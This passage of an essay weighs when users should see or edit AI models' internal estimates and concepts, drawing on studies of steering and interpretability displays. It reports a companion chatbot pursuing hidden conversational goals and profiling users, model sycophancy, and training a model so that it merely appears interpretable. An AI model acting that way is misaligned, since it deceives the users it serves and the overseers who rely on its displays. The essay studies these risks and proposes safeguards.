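Wider access would also create privacy problems. When a chatbot displays its guess about a user's age or income, the user can correct it, but anyone else who sees the screen or the saved records can read it. Correcting a wrong guess also gives the company a fact that the user may never have meant to reveal. Users should therefore be able to clear a guess, or stop the chatbot from using it, without supplying the right value.

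People also differ in how much they want to know. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for a month with Day, a companion chatbot with hidden conversational goals. In interviews afterwards, the researchers revealed Day's goals, its strategies and its profile of each user. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. The researchers recommend transparency on demand, so that people who want the illusion can keep it.

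This seems a reasonable default for a companion's conversational style. It works less well for an estimate that affects the facts a user gets, because users won't ask to see an estimate they don't know exists. A small notice that the chatbot has made an estimate would let users decide whether to see the details.

A provider could also design its display to win trust, and trait displays may raise trust even when they don't change what people do. The provider could do this without inventing any numbers. Suppose a model's sycophancy score is 0.6, and the display divides it by the highest score from a set of test conversations. If the highest score is 1.5, users see 40%. If the provider adds more extreme conversations and the highest score rises to 6, users see 10%, although the model is as sycophantic as before.

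Training a model to fit its display is another danger. In a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B*, a critic objected that training a model's internal concepts to match their labels could make it appear interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. Steerling-8B's concepts do contribute directly to its word scores, so the objection applies mainly to their labels. To check a display, outside researchers would need its concept vectors, its scale and the data behind both, as well as the screen users see.

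Users can mislead themselves even when the provider doesn't mislead them. Panigrahi and colleagues point out that people might keep trying edits until the explanation agrees with what they already believe. A record of every edit, including those that didn't fit the user's beliefs, would make this easier to notice.

### Who should be allowed to edit

Benabdallah (2026) argues in *Interpretative Interfaces* that non-experts should be able to manipulate a model's internals. In Benabdallah's view, people come to understand something by intervening in it, whereas explanations tend to close off questions and leave the system as the authority. The approach is inspired by printed books, which have margins where readers could comment and disagree. Benabdallah's prototype uses GPT-2, a small, old language model. Users will be able to select a word, follow how its representation changes from layer to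 layer, and add notes. Workshops to test the prototype are planned.

The comparison with notes in a book's margins supports annotation better than editing, because a note leaves the book unchanged but an edit changes the model's answer. A note can also be meaningful to its writer but wrong about the model. The point about authority is stronger when the model's estimate of the user changes the facts it gives, as in TalkTuner's answer about flights to Hawaii. Users should then be able to reject the estimate without first persuading the company.

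Jørgensen and Hansen, however, whose method improved steering, describe it as "controlled" damage to the model and consider it less useful in products than in research. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of how easily steering can do accidental damage. Strengthening each of three features of Gemma-3-12B that had ranked highest as candidates for reasoning reduced accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The test was small and used only one strength, but a user who turned up a slider called "reasoning" would expect accuracy to rise.

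Expertise only partly protects users from mistakes, since most of the specialists in Labarta and colleagues' study misunderstood what their slider changed. Edits can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, so providers have a reason to withhold some controls from the public. Goodfire filtered many harmful features out of its demo and invited safety researchers to request access to them. This compromise is workable, but it lets the company decide which features are harmful and who counts as a researcher.

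Users' freedom to edit a model should depend on who a bad edit would harm. A writer who makes her own draft too stiff can press reset, so there is little reason to restrict her. An edit that a hospital applies to every patient's scan needs testing on ordinary cases and a named person responsible for it.

The person affected by a decision may not be the one using the tool. Suppose a letting agency's model has wrongly recorded that an applicant has no references. If only the agency's staff can edit that concept, the applicant depends on their goodwill. But if all applicants can edit it, those without references could falsely record that they have them. A fairer procedure would show the applicant the values the model used, let her submit evidence that one is wrong, and require the agency to correct it and run the model again.

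Such rights help only people who use them. About a third of the participants in Bogani and colleagues' experiments never used the controls, so providers still need to get the original readings right even when users can edit them.
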